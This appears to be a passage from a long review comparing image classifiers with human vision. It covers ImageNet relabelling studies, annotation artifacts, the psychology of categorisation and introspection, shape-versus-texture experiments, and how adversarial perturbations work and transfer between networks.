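*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* shows the effect in a test on 159 pictures of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets that an expert had relabelled. For this test, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) renamed "black-footed ferret" to "domestic ferret". On the 47 pictures where the expert disagreed with ImageNet, the supervised classifiers were right 55% to 57% of the time and GPT-4o 74%. However, 25 of the 47 were domestic ferrets that ImageNet had labelled as something else, and GPT-4o seems to have answered "ferret" very readily, since it recognised all 65 domestic ferrets but only 5 of the 28 polecats.

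SigLIP 2 is a better comparison, because it recognised both animals well (59 of the ferrets and 22 of the polecats). EVA-02 recognised 23 of the polecats but only 39 of the ferrets. ImageNet's training pictures of polecats include domestic ferrets, so EVA-02 may have learned from them to confuse the two.

The same 2026 study by Kisel and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the old labels. It tested two versions of DINOv3, a network that learns from pictures without labels, on 625 relabelled classes. The first version compared each picture with the class names, and the second used the labels of the 11 most similar pictures in ImageNet's training set. Relabelling raised the first version's score by 4.1 points and the second's by 1.4. On pictures whose only valid label differed from the old one, the first scored 36% and the second 27%. The second version had the larger network,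 so its lower score is unlikely to be due to a lack of capacity.

These comparisons support the view that supervised models pick up some of ImageNet's mistakes from its training labels, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Volkov and colleagues' labellers saw suggestions from models, including multimodal language models in a second round of checking, which may have biased the new labels towards those models' answers. This can't fully explain GPT-4o's lead over EVA-02, because GPT-4o already had a similar lead on the earlier labels for 625 classes, which predate that round.

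### Habits of the people who write the examples

Text datasets can record even more about the people who made them, because labellers often write the examples too. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. To build a large dataset, researchers show workers a first sentence and ask them to write a second one for each of the three labels. A quick way to contradict "A man is sleeping" is to write "A man is not sleeping". If many workers do this, the word "not" predicts the label "contradiction".

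A classifier can then do well above chance without seeing the first sentence. Researchers call such cues annotation artifacts, and they test for them by training a classifier on the second sentences alone. A high score shows that the labels are partly predictable without doing the task, so accuracy on that dataset is weak evidence of inference. A model that sees both sentences may still use the first.

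Individual writers have habits too. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) examined this in several language-understanding datasets, including MNLI, which tests inference, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Models did better when given an identifier for each example's writer, and they often did worse on examples by writers who were absent from the training data. If the same few people write both the training and the test examples, a model can therefore score higher by recognising their style. Testing on examples by new writers removes that advantage, but models can still use cues that most writers share.

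### Disagreement that is not error

In audits like these, a label counts as wrong if better-informed labellers would reject it. But some disagreement remains however careful the labellers are. One of the relabelled ImageNet pictures shows a white substance on someone's skin. The setting suggests body paint, but Volkov and colleagues say it could also be sunscreen. When labellers disagree about such a picture, their disagreement accurately reflects what it shows.

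People may also agree on what an animal is but use different words for it. "Weasel" can refer to the whole weasel family in American English, while British usage is narrower. An American labeller who calls a mink a weasel and a British labeller who does not can both be right. A majority vote among such labellers would mostly record where they came from.

To preserve this information, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues introduced the CIFAR-10H dataset in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). Gheibi and Ghazizadeh later used the same dataset. The classifiers that Peterson and colleagues tested did not show human-like uncertainty after ordinary training, but they did after training on the full spread of people's answers. This training also made them more accurate on pictures from increasingly different datasets and harder to fool with deliberately altered pictures.

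Disagreement is rare in this dataset. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) scored each picture by how poorly its single recorded label reflected the human answers, and more than 80% of the pictures scored below 0.1. The same study found that as classifiers become more accurate, the pictures they still get wrong tend to have higher scores, which means people are also less certain about them. This doesn't establish that the classifiers' errors and people's uncertainty have the same causes.

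### Labelling as measurement

Relabelling a dataset replaces one labelling procedure with another. Beyer and colleagues found several valid labels on 14.9% of ImageNet's validation pictures, Tsipras and colleagues on 21.6% of their sample, and Volkov and colleagues on 33.3%. The labellers had different instructions for the same pictures. Volkov and colleagues first asked their labellers to mark every object they could find. Because the result depended on how far each person zoomed in, they then asked only for objects that stand out at first sight.

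Careful training does not remove the problem. In 2024, Kisel and colleagues compared earlier relabelling projects and found that 57.2% of the validation pictures had been examined by more than one project, but only 33% of the full validation set had received identical labels across projects. In the 2026 study of 625 classes, trained labellers rechecked pictures where GPT-4o disagreed with their corrections, without knowing which answers were GPT-4o's. In about half of these cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

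Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that every "ground truth", the usual name for a dataset's reference labels, depends on someone's choices about what to observe, which categories to allow and who assigns them. Different choices would have produced different labels. They contrast treating an expert labeller as an oracle, whose answers are simply correct, with treating one as a sensor, whose limited range and errors users need to know before they rely on its readings.

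One of their examples is a classifier of terrain on Mars. Trained to distinguish 14 types of terrain, it was 74% accurate. After the researchers merged the types into five and trained a new classifier, accuracy on the same pixels was 92%. Which set of labels is better depends on whether the people choosing a landing site need the finer distinctions. Even instrument readings involve such choices. A survey of new impact craters counted a crater as fresh only if there were pictures of the spot from before and after the impact, so some new craters were probably labeled "not fresh".

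Högberg and colleagues conclude that a model's reliability holds only for a particular context, and that researchers should report the choices behind their labels. Some labels do have a correct answer, since a pet ferret is not a black-footed ferret whatever the labelling procedure, but even then a dataset's accuracy depends on who checks the labels. Volkov and colleagues' labellers were not wildlife experts, and all had a European background. They looked up unfamiliar species and objects online, including the abaya, a robe worn by women in parts of the Muslim world, and the researchers acknowledge that cultural nuances may have been lost.

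## How people recognise objects and what reasons they give

ImageNet's labellers marked the pictures that showed a cat, but nobody asked them how they could tell. If asked, many would probably have mentioned whiskers and ears. These features might be part of what makes an animal a cat, the visual cues people use to recognise one, or only what people say when asked for a reason. Psychologists have studied these possibilities separately and found different answers.

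### What makes something a cat

On the traditional view, a category is defined by a list of properties that all its members have and nothing else has. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in 1953 that the things a word refers to may have no property in common and may instead be linked by a "family resemblance". If four things have the properties AB, BC, CD and DE, each shares a property with the next, but none belongs to all four.

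*Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) tested whether everyday categories have this structure. 400 students listed the attributes of items from six categories, including furniture, vehicles and fruit, with 20 items per category and 90 seconds for each item. In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. The attribute common to all fruit was "you eat it", which also applies to other foods.

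Rosch and Mervis then scored each item by how widely the other members shared its attributes. The scores closely matched earlier ratings of how good an example each item was, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a category has a definition, even when they can't produce one, because they are thinking of its best examples, which do share many attributes.

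The edges of these categories are also unclear. *Natural categories* (1978) reports that 30 students judged 540 item-category pairs in two sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about items such as bookends and often changed their own answers between sessions.

Cats probably fit this account less well than furniture does. When Rosch and Mervis repeated the study with pictures from narrower categories, such as chairs, cars and lamps, they found many more attributes that all the members shared. "Cat" is about as narrow as "chair", so nearly every cat in a collection of photographs may have fur, whiskers and pointed ears. These attributes still don't define a cat, because a cat without them would still be a cat.

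This suggests that the deciding feature is hidden. Tobia et al. (2017) describe a thought experiment about a liquid that resembles water but has a different chemical composition. The standard answer among philosophers, following Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, is that it isn't water. Psychologists have found a similar way of thinking in ordinary people and call it psychological essentialism. *Psychological essentialism in children* (2004) defines it as the idea that certain categories, such as "lion", have an underlying reality that people can't observe directly. People need not know what that reality is. *Childhood essentialism* (2025) calls the essence a placeholder, which researchers can detect only indirectly, much as astronomers infer a distant planet from its pull on nearby stars.

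The evidence comes mostly from stories about animals that change. *Metamorphosis* (Hampton, Estes and Simmons, 2007) summarises several of these studies. In one by Frank Keil, older children said that a horse painted with stripes was still a horse, but younger children did not. In another, by Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman, children heard about animals that had lost either their blood and bones or their fur and skin, and judged what the animals were by their insides.

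Hampton and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the belief is less firm than this. They gave 32 students stories in which, for example, a creature that looked and acted like a hummingbird was accidentally contaminated and came to look and act like a bee, but still had hummingbird-like young. On a scale from 1 (the original kind) to 10 (the new kind), students rated the changed animals 8.5 on average for which kind they were typical of, and 4.8 for which kind they were. The 4.8 is an average over 20 students who thought the animals had kept their kind and 12 who thought they had changed it. In a second experiment, separate groups answered the two questions, so nobody had a reason to make the answers differ. Of the 32 students who judged the animals' kind, only 8 consistently put hidden nature first.

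Even so, few students treated looks and behaviour as all that mattered. Many who said an animal had changed kind seemed to reason that because it now behaved differently, its insides must have changed too. In the second experiment, nine of the 32 gave only appearance and behaviour as their reasons. Most of the others would treat whiskers as evidence that an animal is a cat, not as what makes it one.

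A person who learns that the "cat" in a picture was born to raccoons can reconsider whether it is a cat, but an ordinary image classifier has no way to receive that information.

### The cues people use

People recognise objects too quickly to work through a list of features one by one. In a 1996 experiment, Simon Thorpe and colleagues showed people unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to respond if they saw an animal. The participants were right about 94% of the time, and their brain activity began to differ between pictures with and without animals about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared. These results don't show which parts of the picture recognition depends on.

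Shape seems to be one of the most important cues. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, reviews decades of research on how people classify what they see. People generally recognise objects as well from line drawings as from photographs, although the drawings have no colour or texture. They also recognise partly hidden objects well, because they infer the rest.

Children rely on shape when they learn what to call things. In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds a small object of an unfamiliar shape, called it "a dax", and asked which other objects were also daxes. The children tended to extend the name to objects of the same shape, even when their size or material was quite different. The preference was stronger in the older children, and weaker when the researchers asked for a match without using a name. Psychologists call this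 the shape bias. Many image networks lean towards texture instead. A shape bias is compatible with a belief in hidden natures, since shape is often the best visible clue to an object's kind.

Mueller notes that context helps people classify objects, especially when they have little time, although it can also mislead them. A classifier that takes a sofa as evidence for a cat is therefore using context much as people do, but people still recognise a cat easily when it is somewhere unexpected.

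In 2001, Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns introduced Bubbles, a method for finding which parts of a picture people need. They covered photographs of faces except for a few small, soft-edged holes in random places, and asked people to judge the face. Over many trials, they compared what was visible in correct and incorrect trials to find which parts of the face the judgement depended on. People relied mainly on the mouth to decide whether a face was expressive, but the eyes mattered more for other judgements of the same faces. The cues people use in a picture may therefore depend on the task.

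Bubbles needs many trials, so later researchers asked people to mark the important regions themselves. In a game called Clicktionary, one player marks parts of a picture, and these appear on a blank canvas for a partner, who tries to name the object as quickly as possible. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) reports that different players marked very similar regions. These regions had little in common with those highlighted by saliency maps, which predict or record where people look in a picture.

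Clicktionary covered only 200 ImageNet pictures. Its successor, ClickMe, covers far more, though *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes its data as less reliable. ClickMe players had a neural network as their partner, so they could in principle have learned to mark what the network responded to instead of what they themselves would need to recognise the object. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018), which introduced the game, argues that this was unlikely. It also describes a test in which people had to detect animals in briefly shown pictures. Some pictures revealed the regions that ClickMe players had marked, while others revealed the regions that a saliency map ranked highest. People did better with the ClickMe regions.

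This test matters because players choose deliberately where to click, so their clicks are closer to stated reasons than to a measurement of what people use to recognise an object. A player might mark a cat's whiskers simply because they know that cats have whiskers. The brief displays show that the marked regions as a whole help people recognise animals, but not that each marked detail does.

According to *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022), the ClickMe regions lie mostly on the object rather than its surroundings, and particularly on its "front" or "face". A cat's whiskers and ears are in that area, so the reasons people usually give refer to roughly the right place. But the maps can't distinguish the whiskers from the eyes or the outline of the head.

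### The reasons people give

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people often explain their own judgements confidently but get the causes wrong. In one demonstration, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had any effect when the researchers suggested it.

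In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". On average, learning such pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some of them were probably right, since about half of those who gave an intended answer would have given it anyway.

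Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions from general knowledge about what usually causes what. If so, an outsider with the same knowledge should do equally well. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a job application in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. They rated her and then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had never seen the application, guessed the effects from one-line descriptions. For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked her, the women's reports correlated at −0.31 with the real effects, and the outsiders did no better. The reports and the guesses were very similar in both cases,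 so even the accurate reports needn't have come from looking inward.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that people may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) broadens the second point, arguing that people's sense of what the experimenters expected could account for the results.

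Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position was not the immediate cause of the choice. If people examine the stockings from left to right and prefer each pair to the previous one unless it seems worse, they will choose the pair on the far right when all the pairs are identical. Someone who followed this rule would be correct to say that they chose by quality. Newell and Shanks compare this to a person who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. A commentary published with the article adds that there was no good reason to prefer any pair, so whatever reason people gave was bound to be wrong, which makes the case a poor test of introspection.

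*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) has argued that the stocking study tested whether people know what caused their decision process, whereas introspection is about the process itself. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much with reasons such as "it has whiskers", because someone who asks why a picture got the label "cat" wants to know what in the picture caused the label.

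*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can report such causes. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. For homes, the average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, and for films it was 0.57. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

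Morris and colleagues also ran a stricter version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. Each outsider saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for more accurate answers. The outsiders' average correlations were still 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. This is good evidence that people know something about their own choices that others can't work out by watching.

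Recognising a cat at a glance, however, is a different kind of task from the one in Morris and colleagues' study, where participants had a list of attributes in front of them and time to weigh them. Both sides of the dispute treat early visual processing as something people can't observe in themselves. Nisbett and Wilson remark that it would be absurd to ask someone how much they had relied on converging parallel lines to judge depth. They also observe that people usually have no answer to questions about perception, yet people answer "How do you know it's a cat?" fluently. That answer most likely comes from knowledge of what cats look like, although none of these experiments tested people's reasons for recognising an object.

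Such an answer can still be useful because it tells the listener what to look for. It may also be true, since Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report causes correctly when the causes are both noticeable and plausible. Whiskers are a plausible cause, but an experiment like Bubbles is needed to test whether they are an actual one.

### What to compare a model with

A fair comparison of a classifier with people has to include the cues people use as well as the reasons they give, because the two can differ. People might cite whiskers as a reason for saying "cat", but they would still say "cat" if researchers removed the whiskers from a photograph. A classifier whose answers also stayed the same would behave as people do on this test, even though it didn't depend on the feature they cite. A classifier that depended heavily on whiskers would match people's reasons but fail on a cat whose whiskers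 were hidden, which people would recognise easily.

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* compares ClickMe's maps with maps of the regions that most affected various networks' answers. It reports that the more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the less its map resembled people's. This trade-off remained when the researchers compared much coarser versions of the maps, so blurring doesn't explain it. The study also introduced the "harmonizing" method, which trains networks on people's maps as well as on labels. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that this method brings the networks' maps closer to people's, so the mismatch is not inevitable.

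Part of the trade-off could come from ImageNet's labels, which reward a network for learning which of several objects in a picture the label names. The comparison is also uneven because people chose the regions in their maps deliberately, while the networks' maps were calculated. A fairer test would show people and networks the same partly hidden pictures and compare their answers. The task and viewing time would also have to match, because people use different cues for different questions and rely more on context when hurried.

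Agreement on typical examples is weaker evidence. Like people, a network may be more confident about an ordinary chair than about an odd one. But Mueller points out that networks learn from categories that people made, which already have typical and untypical members. The network could pick up that pattern through cues quite different from the ones people use.

The reasons given for a model's answer need a separate check, particularly because people tend to expect a machine to think as they do. Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reasons for their own behaviour with the reasons outsiders gave, and the same comparison would work for a model. The stock list of fur, whiskers and claws would fail this test, even if it were correct, because anyone who knew the answer was "cat" could write it.

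## Experiments that alter the image

Researchers can test whether a classifier's answer depends on some property of a picture by changing only that property and seeing whether the answer changes. Bubbles did this for people by hiding parts of a face. In the best-known experiments on networks, researchers combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. In others, they changed the picture so slightly that people barely noticed, yet the network's answer switched to a different object.

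### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles, from 16 everyday categories. They kept only pictures that all four of their convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 hybrids.

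One altered image shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave the original photograph of the cat a 71.1% probability of being a tabby cat. Its top answer for the altered image was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%.

People saw each hybrid, such as the cat with elephant skin, for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Geirhos and colleagues told them there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers counted only the answers that matched the shape or the texture, and calculated the share that matched the shape. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The result for people is in line with the shape bias that psychologists had found in children.

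Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet was partly responsible, because small details are enough to predict many of its labels. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge had recently demonstrated this with BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that process a picture only in small patches and then pool the results. A BagNet can't register that an animal's ears are above its eyes unless both fit into one patch. The smallest version uses patches of 9 by 9 pixels, less than 0.2% of the area of a 224 by 224 picture. Its top five guesses still included the recorded label for 70.0% of ImageNet's validation pictures, compared with 86.4% for the version with patches of 33 by 33 pixels and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

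The BagNets show that tiny details can predict most of the labels, but an ordinary network that sees the whole picture need not rely on them. To make such details useless, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. After training on the repainted pictures, the smallest BagNet had the right label among its five guesses only 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50. This ResNet-50 also followed the shape in 81% of its answers on the hybrids, up from 22% when trained on the original photographs. The same network design can therefore learn to classify mostly by shape if texture stops predicting the label, as the cross-entropy argument would lead us to expect.

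### Problems with the hybrids

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to this experiment. First, the "texture" in a hybrid also contains colour and pieces of shape. A chair texture, for instance, still contains recognisable parts of chairs. Second, style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture occupies far more of the picture than the shape does, and a network that pools evidence from every position will tend to follow the texture. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes when they were unsure.

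*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) provides direct evidence for the objection about the background. It tested networks on hybrids with the texture erased outside the object. Erasing it raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures had raised scores on the original hybrids. The networks had not changed, so part of their low score must have come from how the pictures were laid out.

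Many of the hybrids are also hard to recognise, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in a sample of them. Agreement between people (kappa) was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could answer with any of their 1,000 labels, on average they named the shape in 4% of the hybrids, the texture in 21%, and neither in about three quarters.

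The shape score hides these failures because it is a ratio. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also found that when they stored the weights of several networks with less and less precision, accuracy on ImageNet fell but the shape score on the hybrids rose.

Kim and colleagues built a new test from separate pictures of shapes and textures, which people recognised much more consistently. For each picture, a network scores 1 if the correct label is its top answer, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. Texture's share of ResNet-50's total score was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old hybrids. This nearly even split depends on the choice of classes. Ten of them, such as clocks and hourglasses, are easy to recognise by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, by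 texture. A network could do equally well on both groups and still rely on fur to classify a cat, which has both a distinctive shape and a distinctive texture.

### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

A network that classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant might still recognise a cat by its shape in a picture without elephant skin. These hybrid images show which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, but not how much it depends on either cue in an ordinary photograph, where both indicate the same answer.

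To measure that, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. They disrupted an object's overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up the shapes of the object's parts. Twenty people saw the same pictures as the networks, for 200 milliseconds each, and chose from a list of names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

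| | Less texture | No colour | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 99.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 92.4 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 86.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 92.5 | 96.9 | 94.9 | 64.7 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 89.2 | 98.7 | 87.0 | 24.0 |
| Vision transformer | 92.1 | 97.7 | 93.0 | 63.6 |
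| CLIP | 94.9 | 98.4 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy with less texture and 83% without the overall shape, but only 28% once the parts were broken up too. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a paw. The tiles in the 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels across, larger than the patches of any BagNet in Geirhos and colleagues' comparison. If the network had relied only on details that small, most of them would have survived the shuffle. On this evidence, a standard ResNet-50 does not work like a BagNet. However, the shuffle also creates ten straight lines where the tiles meet, which could reduce the accuracy of a network that has never seen them.

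Training matters as well as design. A newer training recipe more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after the 6 by 6 shuffle, and CLIP came within a percentage point of people. ResNet-50 also depended more on colour when Burgert and colleagues trained it on medical images, and more on texture when they trained it on aerial photographs.

The study had only twenty participants, and most of its 800 pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence, so they may be unusually clear examples of whatever that network responds to. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that their alterations weaken a cue without removing it. By their measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle because the shuffle weakens its cue more.

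Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each picture by a fixed set of simple measurements of its patterns at different scales and positions, and calculated how well these measurements separated the 16 categories. For any set of pictures, let J be the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

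1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures),

which is 0 if the categories remain as distinct as before and 1 if the differences between them vanish. Jiang and colleagues blurred the pictures to reduce texture and warped them to disrupt shape, using many strengths of each. Where the damage was similar, all five convolutional networks that they tested lost more accuracy from the blur. This reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion and again suggests that texture matters more.

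Jiang and colleagues' result is not decisive either. Blur removes fine edges along with texture, and Burgert and colleagues found that this kind of blur left only about two thirds of the shape. Some of the networks' losses could therefore come from missing contours. The measure of damage also depends on which measurements it includes, and Jiang and colleagues note that their conclusion holds only for the alterations, networks and pictures they used.

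People and networks saw the same altered pictures, so their results can be compared even if the two kinds of damage weren't equally severe. Every network in Burgert and colleagues' table, including the standard ResNet-50, lost more accuracy than people did from every alteration, though the differences were small for the best networks. It remains unsettled whether older networks depend more on texture or on local shape, but people clearly cope better than those networks when either is missing.

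### Vision-language models

Models that combine a vision network with a language model choose the shape in the original hybrids more often than the older networks do, but less often than people do. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) presented the hybrids to such models as multiple-choice questions. Of the answers that matched one of the two cues, 53% to 74% matched the shape, depending on the model. At that time, the only models known to choose the shape as often as people were classifiers built from image generators.

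Gavrikov and colleagues also varied how the question asked for the shape or the texture, which moved one model's shape score between 49% and 72% without much change in its accuracy. At least in these models, a preference for shape or texture therefore depends partly on the question. The wording could have no effect unless the vision network retained information about both cues.

In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to seven sets of conflicting cues and collected ten human answers for every picture. Some pictures combined the coarse light and dark areas of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People named the object in the coarse photograph 79.5% of the time, while the four models in the main comparison did so 42% to 60% of the time. Other pictures had the name of one object written across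 a photograph of another. People named the object in the photograph 67.5% of the time, while the models ranged from 57% to 93%, so some models followed the written word less often than people did.

These percentages partly reflect the viewing conditions. People see more of the fine detail in a combined picture when it is large or close, and Gavrikov and colleagues take the 79.5% as a sign that their participants saw the pictures small or from far away. Prompting changed the models' preferences more for some cues than for others. Asking for the written word raised the rate at which the models chose it to more than 98%, but asking for the coarse or fine photograph never raised the rate above 68%. The researchers then raised the rate for the photographs to at least 87% by training a few extra inputs to the vision network, leaving all its weights unchanged, which shows that the models could use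 either photograph even though a request in words was not enough to make them do it.

Outlines alone are still difficult for many of these models. In *BareBones* (2026), GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, identified 79.0% of the subjects in one set of full-colour pictures but only 49.5% from their silhouettes, so it needed more than the outline to identify some of them. In a test with 200 bird species, no model recognised any silhouette from 137 of them. People would probably fail on many of those birds too, because related species often have nearly the same outline and must be told apart by their markings.

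### Changes that people barely see

The panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon is an adversarial example, a picture that someone has altered to make a model misclassify it. To make one, a program keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the picture, the reverse of what happens in training. The program might start with a photograph of a cat and calculate how a slight change to each colour value would affect the probability the network assigns to "dog". It then moves every value a little in the direction that raises this probability, and repeats the process until the network classifies the picture as a dog.

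Researchers usually limit how far each pixel's colour values, which run from 0 to 255, may move. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used limits between 2 and 32 in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. The pattern of changes is called a perturbation, and it looks like faint noise to people, if they notice it at all.

Such small changes can have a large effect when they add up across a whole image. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose that a model's score for "dog" is a weighted sum of these values and that every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. If each value moves up or down by 2 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.8. The score rises by about 301 if each value instead moves up by 2 where its weight is positive and down by 2 where its weight is negative. A neural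 network is not a weighted sum, but Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, reports that researchers came to attribute this sensitivity to networks behaving too much like one on inputs far from their training examples.

A perturbation made for one network often fools another with a different design and different training pictures, which this arithmetic doesn't explain. Buckner notes that the second network frequently makes the same mistake as the first. That agreement would be surprising if each perturbation exploited an accident in a single network's weights.

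### Training on the perturbations

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the perturbations contain real information about the classes. Their definitions use a task with two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f assigns a number to each picture x, and they scale it so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if its sign tends to agree with the label, that is, if

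the average of y·f(x) is greater than zero.

It is also robust if it remains useful when an opponent may add the worst permitted perturbation δ to every picture, so that

the average of the lowest possible y·f(x + δ) is still greater than zero.

The shape of an animal's head would probably be a robust feature for telling cats from dogs, because a faint perturbation cannot turn a cat's head into a dog's. A pattern in the coat a few pixels wide could be just as useful on ordinary photographs, but a faint perturbation could reverse it. Ordinary training treats both features the same way. As Ilyas and colleagues put it, a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

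They tested whether useful but fragile features exist by building a training set in which almost nothing else could help. They first trained an ordinary network on normal pictures. For each training picture, they then picked a new class at random and perturbed the picture until this network assigned it to that class. Finally, they replaced the picture's label with the new class. For example, a photograph of a cat might be perturbed towards "dog" and then labelled "dog".

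To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary photographs with random labels, so someone who studied it would learn nothing about dogs. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network from scratch on this set, then tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

In a harder version of the experiment, the new class depended on the old one. For instance, every cat might be labelled "dog" and every dog "horse". The visible animal then predicts the label in training, but the same rule gives the wrong answer on the test set. A network that learned to recognise cats by their shape would call every cat in the test set a dog.

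| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. The network trained on cats labelled "dog" could often recognise a real dog, which it can only have learned from the perturbations. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of dogs. This explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since two networks that learn from similar photographs are likely to pick up the same patterns.

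The perturbations might, however, contain faint traces of visible features, such as the edge of a dog's ear. Gabriel Goh, in a published response, found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. They can't easily explain the harder version, in which the visible features in the photographs all point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples don't fit the theory. He constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others, and a new network learns nothing useful from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist.

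The experiment shows that photographs contain predictive patterns that people don't use, and that a classifier can be fairly accurate using only these patterns. Ordinary networks must also be sensitive to these patterns, because a perturbation changes their answers. The experiment does not measure how much the patterns contribute when an ordinary network correctly classifies an unaltered photograph of a cat, since the network may also have used the ears.

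Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a model's answer depends partly on patterns people can't see, an explanation that mentions only fur, whiskers and claws leaves out some of what produced the answer. They think no method of explanation can solve this problem by itself, and that the training has to change so that the model relies on features people can understand.

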